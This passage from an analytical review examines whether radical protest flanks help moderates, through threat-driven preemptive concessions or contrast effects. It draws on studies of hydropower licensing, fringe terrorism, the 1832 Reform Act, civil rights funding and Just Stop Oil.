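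In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, Baron (2014) adds that a firm can lobby legislators instead of changing its practices. Activists can make lobbying more expensive by drawing attention to the issue among the constituents of the legislators whose votes decide the outcome. The firm then lobbies less and regulates itself more.

Voluntary measures by companies seem to reduce demand for laws. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that fairly modest corporate environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A concession that moderates welcome as progress can therefore keep the movement from winning a law that would have achieved more.

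*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models boycotts and regulation together, reaches a similar conclusion. With no active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists and harms firms. With an active regulator, firms do it to keep the regulator from acting, which benefits firms and harms activists.

### When a regulator decides

When a company needs a permit, activists can hurt it by influencing the officials who grant the permit, even if its customers don't care about the protest. Grandy and Hiatt studied this in US hydropower, using 778 licence applications from 574 applicants between 1987 and 2019. A federal commission grants the licences, but a state can delay or block one by refusing to certify that the facility meets state water quality standards.

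The researchers counted newspaper-reported protests on the same waterway within the previous three years as a radical tactic, and activists' formal objections during the public comment period as a moderate one. About 12% of applications faced both at some point. Since most applications eventually succeeded, they looked mainly at how long approval took.

They expected the result to depend on regulators' discretion, meaning their freedom to interpret and apply the law. They measured discretion mainly with an index of state laws protecting private property, which restrict what environmental regulators can do. They treated regulators as having less discretion in states with more of these laws and stricter ones, then split the data at the median.

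The combination of protests and formal objections was associated with a 90% longer wait where regulators had more discretion (about 1,526 extra days on an average wait of 1,695) and a 33% shorter wait where they had less (about 560 fewer days). The standard errors are consistent with a delay of about 25% to 190% in the first group and a reduction of 4% to 53% in the second. For all states together, the estimated effect was a delay, but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

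These figures measure what the combination added after accounting for the numbers of protests and objections. Opposition as a whole did not necessarily speed up dam approvals in states with little discretion, where formal objections were associated with longer waits. Grandy and Hiatt suggest that officials there had to consider objections by law. In states with more discretion, objections had no clear effect on their own.

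That pattern is roughly what the preemption account predicts. Officials who are free to set objections aside may do so until a protest draws attention to their decision and puts their reputation at risk. They can then protect it by taking the moderates' objections seriously. Officials with little discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the law. Grandy and Hiatt argue that legislators can use the protests to portray the whole movement as extreme, which weakens the moderates.

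The researchers did not observe these motives, and a delay is not quite a concession. An objector who wants a safe passage for fish may still not get one, even if the licence is delayed by four years. Protesters may also have chosen the most harmful projects, which would take longer to approve anyway. The low-discretion group had only 187 applications, so if 12% of them faced both tactics, the apparent faster approval is based on about 22 cases. The main pattern still appeared when the researchers measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved, when they looked only at applications that had drawn formal objections, and when they allowed for lasting differences between states. They found no sign that protesters and objectors had coordinated, though they could not rule it out.

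If their explanation is right, a regulator may be easier to move than a company, because a delay mostly hurts the applicant. An agency that loses little by conceding may respond to a threat that would only embarrass it. But the same protest can achieve nothing, or even help the company, if the agency can credibly say that the law leaves it no choice. Activists would then have to pressure legislators.

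Companies can respond to this by settling with the moderates early. In exploratory analyses, Grandy and Hiatt found that protests and objections together delayed licences less when the hydropower company had already addressed the concerns of regulators and moderate groups. A company may therefore have good reason to deal with a cooperative group even when the hostile one cannot drive away any of its customers.

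## Have governments conceded to moderates because they feared radicals?

A government may concede to moderates after a wave of unrest because it fears more unrest, has come to sympathise with the movement, or expects to gain votes by helping it.

Timing is the easiest evidence of motive to find, but it is often the weakest. Chenoweth and Schock cite histories of the US labour movement in which collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised in the early twentieth century. That order fits the preemption account, but whatever helped the socialists organise may also have strengthened the moderate unions.

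Private records are better evidence than speeches of why governments made concessions. In public, a minister may exaggerate a danger to win support for a bill, or deny it to avoid looking weak. Northern Ireland's chief whip had less reason to do either when warning the cabinet in 1968 that agitation would continue without a wider franchise.

Comparing places can also help show why officials conceded. They should have given more where the threat was larger if they acted out of fear, or where votes were at stake if they wanted votes. Who received the concession also matters, because a frightened government has reason to reward people who can make escalation less likely, whereas a sympathetic one has reason to help whoever is suffering most.

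### Terrorism alongside nonviolent campaigns

In *Better the Devil You Know?*, Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019) apply the preemption argument to terrorism by small groups on the fringes of large nonviolent campaigns. They argue that such attacks make a government fear worse violence, because terrorist groups hope to grow and sometimes do. Giving in to the attackers would set a dangerous precedent, and repressing everyone could drive more people to join them. Conceding to the nonviolent leaders avoids both problems, but only if those leaders can keep their supporters from turning to violence. Belgioioso and colleagues expect leaders to control supporters better when a campaign has central leadership and a clear chain of command. In the earlier notation, terrorism raises p, the chance of escalation if the government refuses, and central leadership lowers q, the chance of escalation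 after a concession.

They tested this on 109 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, treating each year of each campaign separately. They counted a year as one of systematic terrorism if groups that shared the campaign's political goals carried out at least three attacks. A substantial gain meant a real change, such as a new policy, the removal of a leader, the start of negotiations or complete success. Conciliatory statements did not count. They also checked that the attacks came before any gains in the same year.

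Campaigns made substantial gains in 43 of the 93 campaign-years with systematic terrorism (46%) and in 77 of the 211 without it (36%), a gap that could be due to chance. Central leadership by itself made even less difference. Campaigns made gains in 40% of the campaign-years with it and 37% of those without it.

The clear result is about the combination. Suppose a campaign with neither systematic terrorism nor a central leadership has a 35% chance of a substantial gain in a given year. The model's estimates then imply the following chances.

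| | No systematic terrorism | Systematic terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| **No central leadership** | 35% | 38% |
| **Central, hierarchical leadership** | 20% | 83% |

Terrorism makes almost no difference in the top row of the table and a very large difference in the bottom row. The 20% is not reliably different from the 35%, so the table is not good evidence that central leadership hurts a campaign without a violent fringe. The 83% is also imprecise, and would be about 45% at the lower end of the margin of error for the combined effect.

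The estimate also depends on few cases. Systematic terrorism and central leadership each occurred in about 31% of campaign-years. If they were unrelated, they would have coincided in only about 30 of 300 campaign-years, and some of those lacked other data the model needed.

Belgioioso and colleagues found no similar result for riots, where the estimate for centrally led campaigns had the opposite sign. They explain that riots are often spontaneous reactions to the police, while planned attacks reveal an organisation that could grow into an insurgency. They also tested a broader measure, whether any violent flank was active alongside the campaign, and found no clear benefit. The estimate for centrally led campaigns was positive but small and very uncertain, so the data can't rule out that other violent flanks have some of the same effect.

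The results fit the preemption account, but the study did not measure fear. A government's weakness may lead to both attacks and concessions, even if neither causes the other. The study also counted the start of negotiations as a gain, so central leadership may matter simply because it gives the government someone to negotiate with, rather than because leaders can control their supporters.

These campaigns also had sweeping aims, typically regime change or independence, and most took place outside democracies. Belgioioso and colleagues expect the few in democracies to be unusual, because people there can usually pursue their demands through ordinary politics. The results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a movement asks an elected government for a new regulation. The researchers also warn that fringe violence harms nonviolent campaigns in many ways, including by lowering participation,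 and that it may prevent strong moderate organisations from forming.

### Thailand, Albania and Sri Lanka

Belgioioso and colleagues chose Thailand and Albania as cases where the mechanism they propose should be visible if it exists, so the two cases illustrate the argument more than they test it.

In Thailand, the publisher Sondhi Limthongkul drew thousands to weekly rallies against the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, after the government took Sondhi's talk show off television in 2005. In January 2006, attackers targeted Thaksin and the justice ministry, and radical student factions threatened violence. Sondhi called for peaceful protest, and in February a broad coalition, the People's Alliance for Democracy, formed to demand Thaksin's resignation. On 24 February Thaksin dissolved parliament and called an election, citing intelligence reports that "ill-intentioned people" were trying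 to infiltrate the protests and start violence.

Both the timing and the stated reason fit the preemption account. But Thaksin was speaking in public, and blaming unnamed troublemakers let him retreat without admitting that the protesters had a point. The moderates in the alliance also included factions of the Thai military, and he might reasonably have worried more about them than about students on the fringe.

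Albania's communist government faced mass demonstrations in the second half of 1990. Its economy was failing, and other communist regimes in Europe had already collapsed. Violence that November included lynchings of police officers and attacks on public buildings, and the president, Ramiz Alia, warned of anarchy. In December, moderates founded the Democratic Party with the communist leadership's tacit consent. Its leader, Arben Imami, denounced the violence and offered peaceful dialogue. Alia met the new party's leaders, dismissed five members of the politburo and promised multi-party elections.

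Here the concession went to the people the theory would predict. But the violence seems closer to rioting than to organised terrorism, and riots showed no benefit in the statistical analysis. The concession also did not restore calm. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch write in *Hierarchy and Central Leadership Help Nonviolent Campaigns Prevail When Fringe Terrorism Occurs* that Alia eventually stepped down because violence was escalating quickly.

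The third case, Sri Lanka, is meant to show what happens when moderates are weak. Tamil parties formed a united front in 1972 to oppose discrimination by the Sinhalese-dominated government, but the front never became the accepted voice of the Tamil population or isolated the groups that favoured violence. By the late 1970s those groups were no longer a fringe. One of them, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, displaced the moderates, and the conflict became a civil war that the government won in 2009.

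This resembles the earlier example in which the threat is huge and the moderates restrain nobody. But the Sri Lankan government had already shut the main Tamil parties out of political influence in the early 1970s, before the militants became powerful. Moderates whose methods win nothing have trouble keeping followers, so the Tamil moderates' weakness may have been partly a result of the government's refusal to concede, as well as a reason for it.

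### Why other studies find no benefit

Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government or to win independence or secession. Campaigns succeeded in 22 of the 48 cases where an armed group was also fighting (a "violent flank"), or 46%, and in 35 of the 58 where none was, or 60%. With so few campaigns, those figures are compatible with a violent flank lowering the success rate by about 33 percentage points or raising it by about 4. A large general benefit therefore looks unlikely, but the data can't show whether violent flanks do harm or make no difference.

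The success rate was lowest, at 41%, when the armed group had emerged from within the campaign, compared with 53% when the group was separate. Chenoweth and Schock found no clear effect in either direction after they controlled for factors such as democracy, population and the strength of the state. They caution that the sample is too small for much confidence.

They did find that campaigns with violent flanks were smaller, averaging about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others, after adjusting for the size of the country. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed, so a violent flank could reduce a campaign's chances by keeping people at home. Low turnout could also lead to violent flanks, if people take up arms because too few will join the peaceful protests.

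Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, ran regressions on campaigns from the same data project that Belgioioso and colleagues later used. Radical flanks made state repression more likely and more severe, and campaigns with radical flanks mobilised fewer people after repression. But the flanks did not necessarily harm a campaign's overall progress. They may have prompted some concessions while making it harder to mobilise, or they may have had little effect on the government's decisions.

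Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Chenoweth and Schock counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak, and treated limited success as failure. Belgioioso and colleagues counted the start of negotiations as a gain. Preemptive concessions are usually partial, so the looser measure is better at detecting them, though it can also count talks that lead nowhere. Belgioioso and colleagues also got similar results when they counted only complete success.

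The studies also define a violent flank differently. Chenoweth and Schock counted any armed group in the country, including one with a separate cause. Belgioioso and colleagues required shared political goals and repeated attacks in the same year, which is closer to a flank within one movement.

Still, none of these studies finds a reliable benefit from violent flanks as a whole, and Belgioioso and colleagues find a benefit only in a particular combination. Chenoweth and Schock also cite the sociologist William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945, in which less militant groups did no better when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests.

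Chenoweth and Schock looked for ways violent flanks might matter in four campaigns: the "People Power" movement in the Philippines, the 1988 uprising in Burma, and the struggle against apartheid in South Africa in 1952–61 and in 1983–94. One possible mechanism, which is close to preemption, was that violent actors create a crisis and the government then resolves it in favour of the nonviolent ones. They found no clear evidence of this in any of the four campaigns.

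US policy toward the Philippines still offers some support for the idea. Communist insurgents had been fighting the dictator Ferdinand Marcos since 1969. During the 1980s, US officials began to cultivate the democratic opposition as an alternative to the insurgents, and in 1986 the US government abandoned Marcos. Chenoweth and Schock classify this as outside support for a more acceptable group. But if American officials helped the moderates because they feared a communist victory, their motive was preemptive, even though the Marcos government conceded nothing for that reason. There is also reason to doubt this support, because corruption and economic decline had already alienated much of the elite, and mass defiance by unarmed people finally drove Marcos out.

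The evidence from South Africa is similarly mixed. In the 1980s, white students, churches and foreign supporters backed the unarmed movement. Chenoweth and Schock judge that the armed wing of the African National Congress had a weak positive effect overall, but they attribute the crisis mainly to strikes and ungovernable townships. The government had good reason to fear escalation, but much of the escalation it feared was more peaceful noncooperation by the people asking for change.

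### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 allows a finer comparison because riots broke out in some places and not others between two elections. The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked that November and ended by the spring of 1831. The rioters were landless farm labourers angry about wages, unemployment and new machinery. They could not vote, and there is little sign that they were an organised movement for parliamentary reform.

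Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots against England's 244 constituencies. Voters went to the polls in the summer of 1830, just before the main wave, and again in the spring of 1831, in what was effectively a referendum on the Reform Bill, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. Each additional riot within 10 kilometres of a constituency was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of its seats. Their share was about 5 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots nearby than in the quarter with the fewest.

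The Whigs' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, but their estimate that the riots alone would have raised the share to 48.1% implies closer to two-fifths.

Several checks support Aidt and Franck's argument. The riots did not predict how well the Whigs had done in 1830, though they should have if places that already favoured reform had simply rioted more. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Because the riots spread along the roads from Kent, Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travel time from the village where the rioting began to predict how many riots it would experience. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies produced estimates two to five times as large as the basic one.

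Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes those larger estimates, which are based on travel time. Saiegh argues that they differ from the basic estimates because the original analysis ignored differences in how the riots affected different places and assumed that each extra riot mattered equally. Saiegh concludes that the historical evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution drove support for the Whigs.

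If the riots did move voters, fear explains the shift better than sympathy. The bill gave the labourers neither the vote nor higher wages, so a voter who mainly pitied them had little reason to support it. A wish for order does not explain the shift either, because both parties approved of suppressing the riots by force. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters saw limited reform as a way to stop radical leaders from uniting the rural and urban poor. News of the 1830 revolutions in France and Belgium would have made that danger easier to imagine.

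Riots seem to have influenced Members of Parliament less than they influenced voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck analysed the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 to 301. They compared members from areas with more and less violence, petitioning and peaceful agitation, and estimated who stood to gain or lose from the redrawing of seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but they detected none from rural unrest, including the Swing riots. Petitions and public agitation for reform mattered more than fear. Many members did not live in the constituencies they represented, which may be why riots there influenced them less.

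Members from counties that would gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. The Whig leaders expected property owners and the growing industrial cities to favour their party, and had sought parliamentary reform long before the riots. The bill had a majority of one, so almost any influence can look decisive. Aidt and Franck estimate that it would have failed without the urban unrest, the peaceful agitation or the members' self-interest.

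In November 1830 the prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that the aim of reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This is unusually direct evidence of motive, though it was also a good argument to put to nervous aristocrats. Investors seem to have taken the danger seriously too. Aidt and Franck cite research by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that the yield on British government bonds rose as unrest grew before the act and fell once it had passed. The bond prices are good evidence of a threat, but they don't establish that fear of it changed how members voted.

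The final stage looked less like a radical flank effect. Unrest broke out in industrial towns after the Lords rejected the bill and Grey resigned in May 1832. The king then gave up trying to form a Tory government and agreed to create new peers if necessary. The Tory lords gave way to avoid losing their majority. Some historians believe middle-class reform organisations supported the unrest. If so, the pressure came partly from people who expected to benefit from the bill.

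If Aidt and Franck's original estimates are right, fear best explains the local shift among voters. Electoral interest and organised public demand explain better than fear why the Whigs introduced the bill and why it survived the vote in March 1831. Sympathy for the rioters explains very little of either the shift among voters or the bill's progress.

Evidence from other European countries also supports a role for fear. According to Democratic Audit, the odds of suffrage reform rose by 75% after a revolution in a neighbouring country, which would turn a 10% chance of reform into about 16%. Foreign revolutions are a useful test because domestic reformers did not usually cause them. But news of a revolution can encourage reformers as well as frighten rulers, so fear may not explain the whole increase.

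### Did riots expand American welfare?

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments expand relief to calm disorder and restrict it again once order returns. One of their main examples was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a US programme that paid cash to poor families, mostly headed by single mothers. The number of recipients more than doubled during the 1960s, when riots spread through black neighbourhoods in many American cities.

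Welfare rolls grew during a period of riots, but that alone does not show why officials allowed the growth. *The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (Fording 2001) tested two theories. On the pluralist view, unrest is one way a group makes its needs known, and elected officials respond to it as they would to other political demands. On the social control view, officials mainly want to restore order, and may use prisons as well as welfare to do it. Fording compared states over time, relating black political violence to the share of people receiving AFDC and the rate of imprisonment. The results largely supported the social control view.

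Looking at imprisonment as well as welfare helps to separate sympathy from fear of disorder as motives. A government that wants to relieve poverty has no obvious reason to respond to riots by imprisoning more people, while one that wants to prevent unrest may both expand welfare and imprison more people. Fording's conclusion therefore favours fear of disorder as the explanation.

Other causes contributed in the same years. In 1968 and 1969, the Supreme Court struck down rules that some states had used to keep poor families off the welfare rolls. Piven and Cloward also gave electoral interest a large role, because Democratic leaders needed the votes of black people who had moved to northern cities. Fear and electoral interest overlap in an elected government, since much of what officials fear from disorder is losing office.

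The welfare case also has no clear moderate organisation that received the concession. The money went to poor families, many of them in the neighbourhoods where people had rioted. The case supports the claim that governments pay to prevent escalation, but not that they do it by paying moderates.

Governments might have offered moderates something less than real reform. Belgioioso and colleagues mention a 1978 study by Carol McClurg Mueller, which found that violence in the civil rights era made authorities more willing to offer short-term symbolic reassurance. Under the calculation described earlier, officials would prefer such gestures when real reform would harm their interests more than they expect it to protect them.

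### Who paid the civil rights organisations?

In Haines's evidence, moderates and radicals do belong to separate organisations. His 1984 article tracked the income that seven major civil rights organisations received from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. Over the decade, moderate groups such as the National Urban League and the NAACP received substantially more money. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) lost much of their outside support after they turned towards Black Power in the mid-1960s.

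In Gupta's scheme, this is the outcome in which moderates gain and radicals lose. A donor who wanted to isolate the radicals would have aimed for this result, but donors could also have produced it without fearing radicals. A donor who supported integration and disliked separatism might stop giving to CORE and give the same money to the Urban League. Such switching would not explain why the combined income of the seven groups also rose, but new donors had reasons other than fear to give, including the publicity that protest brought to segregation.

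The timing of the funding suggests that funders' motives changed during the 1960s. Early in the decade, donors also gave generously to SNCC and CORE, the groups organising confrontations. People who mainly wanted to prevent confrontations would probably not have funded those groups, so sympathy and attention are better explanations for that period. After the riots of the mid-1960s, foundations, corporations and government gave more money, much of it to moderate organisations. Fear of further riots is a more plausible motive for this later funding, especially from companies with property in the affected cities.

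The evidence from federal policy is similarly mixed. After mobs attacked the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South in 1961 to challenge segregation, Kennedy administration officials encouraged civil rights groups to concentrate on registering voters, and private foundations paid for much of that work. The administration wanted fewer confrontations, but it could also expect most new black voters to support Democrats.

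Many donors, such as individual church members, were not targets and had nothing to concede. The preemption account fits better when the donor was a government or a company that also had to decide whether to hire black workers or change its policies. Even then, paying a moderate organisation could be a way to avoid making those changes.

Chenoweth and Schock point out that funding is only an intermediate outcome, but a grant can be a preemptive concession even if it doesn't lead to new laws. A bigger problem is that Haines's totals show who received the money but not why donors gave it. The Urban League, for example, worked with employers to find jobs for black workers. A company that began to fund it after a riot may have hoped to prevent another, but it may also have wanted a better reputation or more trained staff.

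## Can radicals help moderates without threatening anyone?

Radicals may have increased donations to moderate civil rights groups in the 1960s simply by changing how donors saw the moderates or the issue.

The best-known explanation that doesn't depend on threat is the contrast effect, in which moderates seem more reasonable, or easier to identify with, in comparison with radicals. Radicals can also draw attention to an issue, leading people who start to care about it but dislike the protesters to look for a milder group to support. Finally, radicals may change which demands seem reasonable. After hearing a call to end fossil fuel use within a year, people may regard a 15-year phase-out as a compromise. Activists often call this shifting the Overton window, the range of policies the public is willing to consider.

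These explanations have an advantage over preemption, because the radicals don't have to be able to hurt anyone. People only have to notice them, which a few dozen activists can achieve. If the resulting support for a moderate group's proposal leads a minister to adopt it, the radicals may have helped win a concession even though the minister never feared them.

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022 to stop new oil and gas projects, began by disrupting oil depots to try to force concessions. It later turned to museums, roads and sporting events. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2023), based on interviews with 12 members, describes a shift towards making the group's demand look moderate. Throwing soup at a painting costs an oil company nothing, so if it helps a moderate environmental group, preemption is probably not the reason.

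### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the contrast effect in two online experiments. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical demands, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. The second group was always moderate, and its description never changed.

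The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, recruited in equal numbers from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, targeted meat companies and in some cases advocated violence. The climate experiment had 1,656 participants and a similar design. The first group wanted to end either fossil fuel use in cars and buildings within 15 years or all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property.

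When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Participants in the climate experiment were also more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. The radical group became much less popular, and in the animal rights experiment it lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

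Radical demands had much less effect. In the animal rights experiment, they made participants identify more with the moderate group but did not clearly increase support for it. In the climate experiment, they had no clear effect on any rating of the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people treat a group's actions as better evidence about it than its carefully worded aims.

This is discouraging for AI pause groups that hope to help moderates through contrast, because these groups combine a sweeping demand with peaceful tactics. Participants who first read about a group with that combination rated the moderate group 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale and 1.75 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who first read about a group with moderate demands and tactics. Differences this small could be due to chance.

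However, the climate experiment was an imperfect test of whether extreme demands make milder ones look reasonable. The moderate group educated the public, lobbied governments and promoted good environmental practice, but its description gave no date for ending fossil fuel use. Participants therefore could not compare the radicals' one-year deadline with a milder one.

### Why contrast might work

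Simpson and colleagues propose that radical tactics make the moderates' tactics look less extreme, so people identify more with the moderates and therefore support them more. The averages fit this explanation. In the climate experiment, radical tactics by the first group lowered the perceived radicalness of the moderates' tactics from 19.1 to 14.9 out of 100 and raised identification with the moderates from 53.8 to 59.0.

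The researchers measured identification but did not vary it independently, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it. Participants also thought that other people were more supportive of the moderates when the first group used radical tactics. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. Radical tactics therefore seem to have also caused some guilt by association, but the benefits outweighed it.

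The experiments probably sharpened the contrast between moderates and radicals. Participants read about one group immediately after the other, whereas people outside an experiment may hear about them weeks apart and remember only that climate activists caused trouble. Politicians or newspapers may also tell them that the groups are the same. But the moderates in the experiments never criticised the radicals, and Simpson and colleagues think such criticism could have increased the moderates' gains, as it seems to have done in the Texas equal rights campaign.

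Everyone in these experiments read about two groups, so the results show what happens when a moderate group is paired with a radical group instead of another moderate one. The experiments didn't test what happens when a radical group joins a movement that previously had only one prominent organisation.

### Later experiments disagree

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments before they knew of Simpson's results. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a larger and a smaller protest group. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third only the smaller group was violent. The researchers asked participants whether they would join each group's protests, give it money or share its posts.

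The first experiment, with 485 people in the UK, concerned a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. Support for the larger, peaceful group was 4.12 out of seven when the smaller group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful. This difference is 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times the gain that Simpson and colleagues found. The violent group did not clearly lose support by appearing beside a peaceful one.

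The second experiment, with 455 people in the US, used a campaign against fracking and found nearly the reverse. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could be due to chance. Support for the violent group was 1.91 when the larger group was peaceful and 2.70 when both were violent, so contrast mainly hurt the radicals. The article in this experiment said the groups had split over tactics, which may have affected how participants saw them, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

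Dasch and colleagues also found that the peaceful group in the fracking experiment gained among people more sympathetic to environmental causes. But the difference between them and unsympathetic people was not statistically clear, so this may not be a real exception.

In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates. The sample was less conservative than the original and included fewer women. It was large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effect, but an effect as small as Simpson's would require about 1,600 people.

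The table gives each gain in support for the moderates in standard deviations, with approximate 95% margins of error calculated from the published results.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain for moderates | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
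| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, catering | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

All of these results except the original catering experiment's are compatible with a gain of about 0.14, so the failed replication is a reason to doubt that experiment's unusually large effect but not the smaller one.

A much larger French experiment is harder to reconcile with the small effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four kinds of protest, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, on a representative sample of 8,001 people. Compared with a control condition, extreme tactics did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the five conditions were of similar size, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 quite reliably. Extreme tactics also reduced support for climate policies, which is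 a loss to the whole cause. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reported a similar loss in five of six experiments.

The French result may differ because of the country, the protests or the comparison with a control condition. The contrast effect seems to be small where it occurs, and moderates cannot rely on it.

### The motorway protests

In a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability*, Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden tested whether something similar happens when people encounter a real protest campaign through the news. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had learned of the plan in advance and arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey the same people before and after. The first survey had 1,741 respondents, of whom 1,415 completed the second.

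The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. The share of people who supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the share who supported its goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

The study had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, and the UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time. Social Change Lab accepts that the conference could explain the overall rise in support. Its argument for a flank effect is based on the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support, which appeared for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies.

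But that link is weak. Average support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.06 points on its scale. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points of extra support, but average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. That increase in awareness therefore corresponds to about 0.02 points of support, roughly a third of the total rise.

The measure of awareness also has problems. Around 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation that the researchers had invented. Comparing each person's answers over time helps, because someone who always exaggerates will show little change. But someone who followed the climate news more closely that fortnight could have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth. Presenting the two groups together in the survey may also have increased the contrast between them.

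Respondents whose awareness increased were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth, and they were no more supportive of climate policies. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* lists an end to new oil and gas licences, Just Stop Oil's own demand, among these policies. The campaign may have made Friends of the Earth slightly more popular, but the survey provides no evidence that it increased support for either group's goals.

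### Does attention help moderates?

Disruptive protest attracts attention. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil considerably more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth between March 2022 and March 2025. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after coverage of the group had risen. The researchers think the connection is unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't claim to have proved cause and effect, since the government and opposition were also arguing about licences.

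The attention often went to the protesters rather than their demand. Only about 14% of articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned licences, and coverage of licensing did not rise when coverage of the group peaked. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

Over a longer period, disruption may change how people talk about an issue. In an article for Big Issue, Social Change Lab reports that Google searches for terms such as "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" rose by 2,000% in 2019, with spikes around major acts of civil disobedience. Large youth climate marches also spread around the world that year, so it is hard to know how much of the rise radical tactics caused.

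Moderates are well placed to use such attention if they can explain the issue to people who dislike the radicals. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* recommends that radical and moderate groups stress similar grievances for this reason. The public sometimes seems able to separate protesters from their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. The researchers found no evidence that extreme tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement, though such tactics can put people off the activists themselves. This finding does not show that the tactics increased support for the movement.

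### Do extreme demands make others seem reasonable?

There is less evidence that radical protest changes which demands people find reasonable. In a German survey experiment, Joly and colleagues found that people disliked obstructive climate protests, but the protests did not significantly change support for the activists' goals. In Britain, more people supported than opposed Just Stop Oil's demand for a ban on new licences in May 2023, but by July more opposed it. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly its May 2023 level. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to the Conservative government's campaign for new licences, because it was Conservative voters who changed their minds.

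None of this rules out a gradual shift. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't reproduce years of hearing a once-extreme idea, and people who come to accept the idea may not remember who first proposed it. A survey could also miss a change among the politicians and journalists who decide which proposals to discuss. Still, the evidence that radicals can change how people see a moderate group is stronger than the evidence that they can change which policies people support.

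### From approval to concessions

None of these studies observed a target making a decision. The experiments asked people how they felt about a group and what they might do for it, and the motorway survey asked similar questions about real organisations. People who say they would donate may never do so, and a donation is a concession only if it comes from the target.

Simpson and colleagues argue that public support matters partly because it can later influence laws and institutions. For that to happen here, the gain in support would have to last, and officials would have to notice it and care about the voters who changed their minds. A gain of two or three percentage points could matter in a close election, but not if those voters still vote for the same party.

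The Labour government elected in 2024 maintained its ban on new North Sea licences, and Just Stop Oil claimed victory in March 2025 when it announced the end of its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign. Even if the campaign influenced Labour, the party might have been responding to publicity, its own voters or the prospect of more disruption.

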